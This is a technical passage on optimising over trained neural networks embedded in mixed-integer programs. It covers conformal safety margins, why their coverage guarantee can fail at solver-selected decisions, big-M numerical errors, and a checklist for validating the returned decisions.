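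The method of Ovalle and colleagues, C-MICL, puts such a margin into the MILP. A second network $u(x)$ estimates how large the first network's error is at each input. The method divides each held-back error by $u(x)$ and takes the quantile $q$ of the results. A requirement that the outcome be at least 50 then becomes

$$f(x)-q\,u(x)\ge50 .$$

The margin is wider where the second network predicts larger errors. The MILP contains two networks regardless of the number of data points. For classification, the method uses the classifier's scores instead of a second network.

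Their theorem states that any solution of this MILP is truly feasible with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk. It has three conditions:

- The held-back points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.
- The interval $f(x)\pm q\,u(x)$ contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ among truly feasible points, and also among truly infeasible ones.
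- Once we know whether a point is truly feasible, whether the MILP accepts it tells us nothing about whether its interval contains the true outcome.

The last condition assumes more than the theorem concludes. The MILP accepts a decision only if the whole interval lies within the allowed range. If an accepted decision is truly infeasible, its true outcome lies outside that range and therefore outside the interval. The intervals for accepted infeasible decisions so have zero coverage, while the proof requires at least $1-\alpha$. The condition can hold only if the MILP practically never accepts an infeasible decision.

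Without that condition, ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only that a random decision is both accepted and infeasible with probability at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10% and the MILP accepts 20% of random decisions, up to half of the accepted ones could be infeasible.

In their own tests, Ovalle and colleagues optimised the design of a methane reactor for 100 random sets of costs. With a 90% target, at least 90% of C-MICL's decisions were truly feasible for each of four types of model. Single models without a margin always missed the target, and ensembles came close only with neural networks. C-MICL's designs cost about 7% more than those from the other neural-network methods, but C-MICL was about a hundred times as fast as the ensembles. In a second test, on the palatability of food baskets, only C-MICL reached the 90% target, though the "true" palatability came from another neural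 network, trained on all the data.

### Whether the guarantee survives optimisation

Conformal coverage applies to random points, not to a decision selected by the solver. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove with a small example that coverage can then give no information about whether the decision is feasible.

In a simple example, two decision variables $u$ and $v$ lie between 0 and 1. The true rule is $u+v\le1$, but the model has learned $v\le1$, so it underestimates the left-hand side by $u$. A margin that covers this error at 80% of random points is about 0.8, which tightens the learned constraint to $v\le0.2$. Every user wants $v$ as large as possible, but some prefer a small $u$ and others a large one. The solver returns the feasible point $(0,\,0.2)$ for the first group and the infeasible point $(1,\,0.2)$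 for the second. If half the users prefer a large $u$, half the decisions break the rule. Raising the coverage to 99% changes the second point to $(1,\,0.01)$, which reduces the size of the violation but leaves half the decisions infeasible.

They also measured the effect on the methane reactor, the Williams–Otto chemical plant and the design of Hanoi's water network. The table gives the share of returned decisions that were truly feasible. The conformal margins had a target coverage of 90%.

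| Method | Reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 51% | 63% | 49% |
| Constant conformal margin | 52% | 65% | 52% |
| C-MICL | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| C-MICL, error model retrained on returned and boundary decisions | 88% | 77% | 57% |
| Correction fitted to errors at returned decisions | 93% | 92% | 90% |

The constant margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs but made almost no difference to the decisions. The last three methods are compared at equal cost, so the correction's advantage does not come from more cautious designs.

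These results don't directly contradict those of Ovalle and colleagues, because the learned constraints and cost functions were different. But another experiment by Thind and colleagues was closer to the original. It used the same reactor, drew costs in the same way, and combined a neural network with C-MICL's scaled margin. Coverage at the returned decisions fell below 90% in all five repetitions. The guarantee therefore doesn't generally hold when the inputs are optimised, although the margin may work well on a particular problem.

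A valid guarantee has to come from testing the decisions that the optimiser returns. Thind and colleagues fix the margin first, then draw 300 new cost functions, solve each problem and check every decision against the true constraint. They certify the margin if at most 19 decisions violate it. With this threshold, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the 40 margins in their study is certified despite a true violation rate above 12%. They retested 22 certified margins on new problems, and the highest violation rate was 5%. The eight rejected margins they retested had rates between 13% and 20%.

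The certification adds nothing to the MILP, but it requires 300 true evaluations, and choosing the margin took another 1,500. The certification holds only for problems drawn from the same distribution and for the solver used in the test. A stronger solver may find different decisions, so replacing the solver means repeating the test.

### Numerical error

A solver can also return a wrong value for the network itself, because an oversized big-M constant lets a neuron that counts as inactive produce an output. The default tolerance for binary variables is $10^{-5}$, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. With $U=10^6$, an inactive neuron can therefore output up to $10^6\times10^{-5}=10$. If both big-M constants for the controller's first neuron were this large, the error could add 30 to the predicted value, although the network's true maximum is 1.5. With the correct bound of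 0.5, the neuron could output at most 0.000005 while inactive.

AIMMS's *Integrality Focus*, a manual page for an optimisation package, calls this problem "trickle flow" and describes a solver setting that reduces it. Tight pre-activation bounds address the cause. Gurobi also logs a warning about very large coefficients or bounds, and its support guidance recommends keeping constraint coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

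Running the original network on the returned decision exposes such an error. The solver might report 31 for $(1,0)$, while the network gives 1. The same test catches a wrong weight or a forgotten rescaling of the inputs if the mistake changes the output at that decision. If the network's output has a limit, one should check the recomputed output against it too.

But this check can't reveal a better decision that the solver wrongly excluded because a big-M constant was too small or a rounding error made it discard the wrong branch. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that there is no simple way to check that a mixed-integer result is optimal, and that the company can't prove that a returned solution is optimal.

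One can test a reported optimum by searching for an allowed decision with a clearly higher network output, which would show that something is wrong. Gradient ascent from many starting points takes little compute, but failing to find such a decision does not prove that the optimum is correct. For stronger evidence, one can use a neural network verifier to try to prove independently that no allowed decision gives an output above the reported optimum by more than a small tolerance.

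### A checking procedure

Someone who has to approve such a system can ask for the following checks:

1. **Inspect the data.** Find out which decisions the records cover and which validity domain keeps the solver near them. Ask for examples of returned decisions at the edge of that domain.
2. **Recompute every decision.** Run the original network on it and check the operating constraints outside the solver. Reject the decision if the values differ by more than an agreed tolerance.
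3. **Read the solver's report.** Look at the final optimality gap and any numerical warnings, and decide in advance what the system does if the solver finds no feasible decision.
4. **Try to beat the optimum.** Run the network on past decisions, random allowed decisions and the results of gradient ascent.
5. **Measure the truth.** Draw new cases at random from the conditions in which the system will operate, solve them, and test the decisions in a trusted simulator or a safe trial. If 59 independent cases produce no violation, one can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. The same cases give an estimate of the average optimisation bias.
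6. **Compare true values.** Test the current way of making the decision, and a simple model such as a linear regression, on the same cases. The network's own forecast of the improvement is not evidence, because the solver selected the decision for its high forecast.
7. **Repeat after changes.** A new network, constraint, solver or operating condition can lead to different decisions, so the earlier results may no longer apply.
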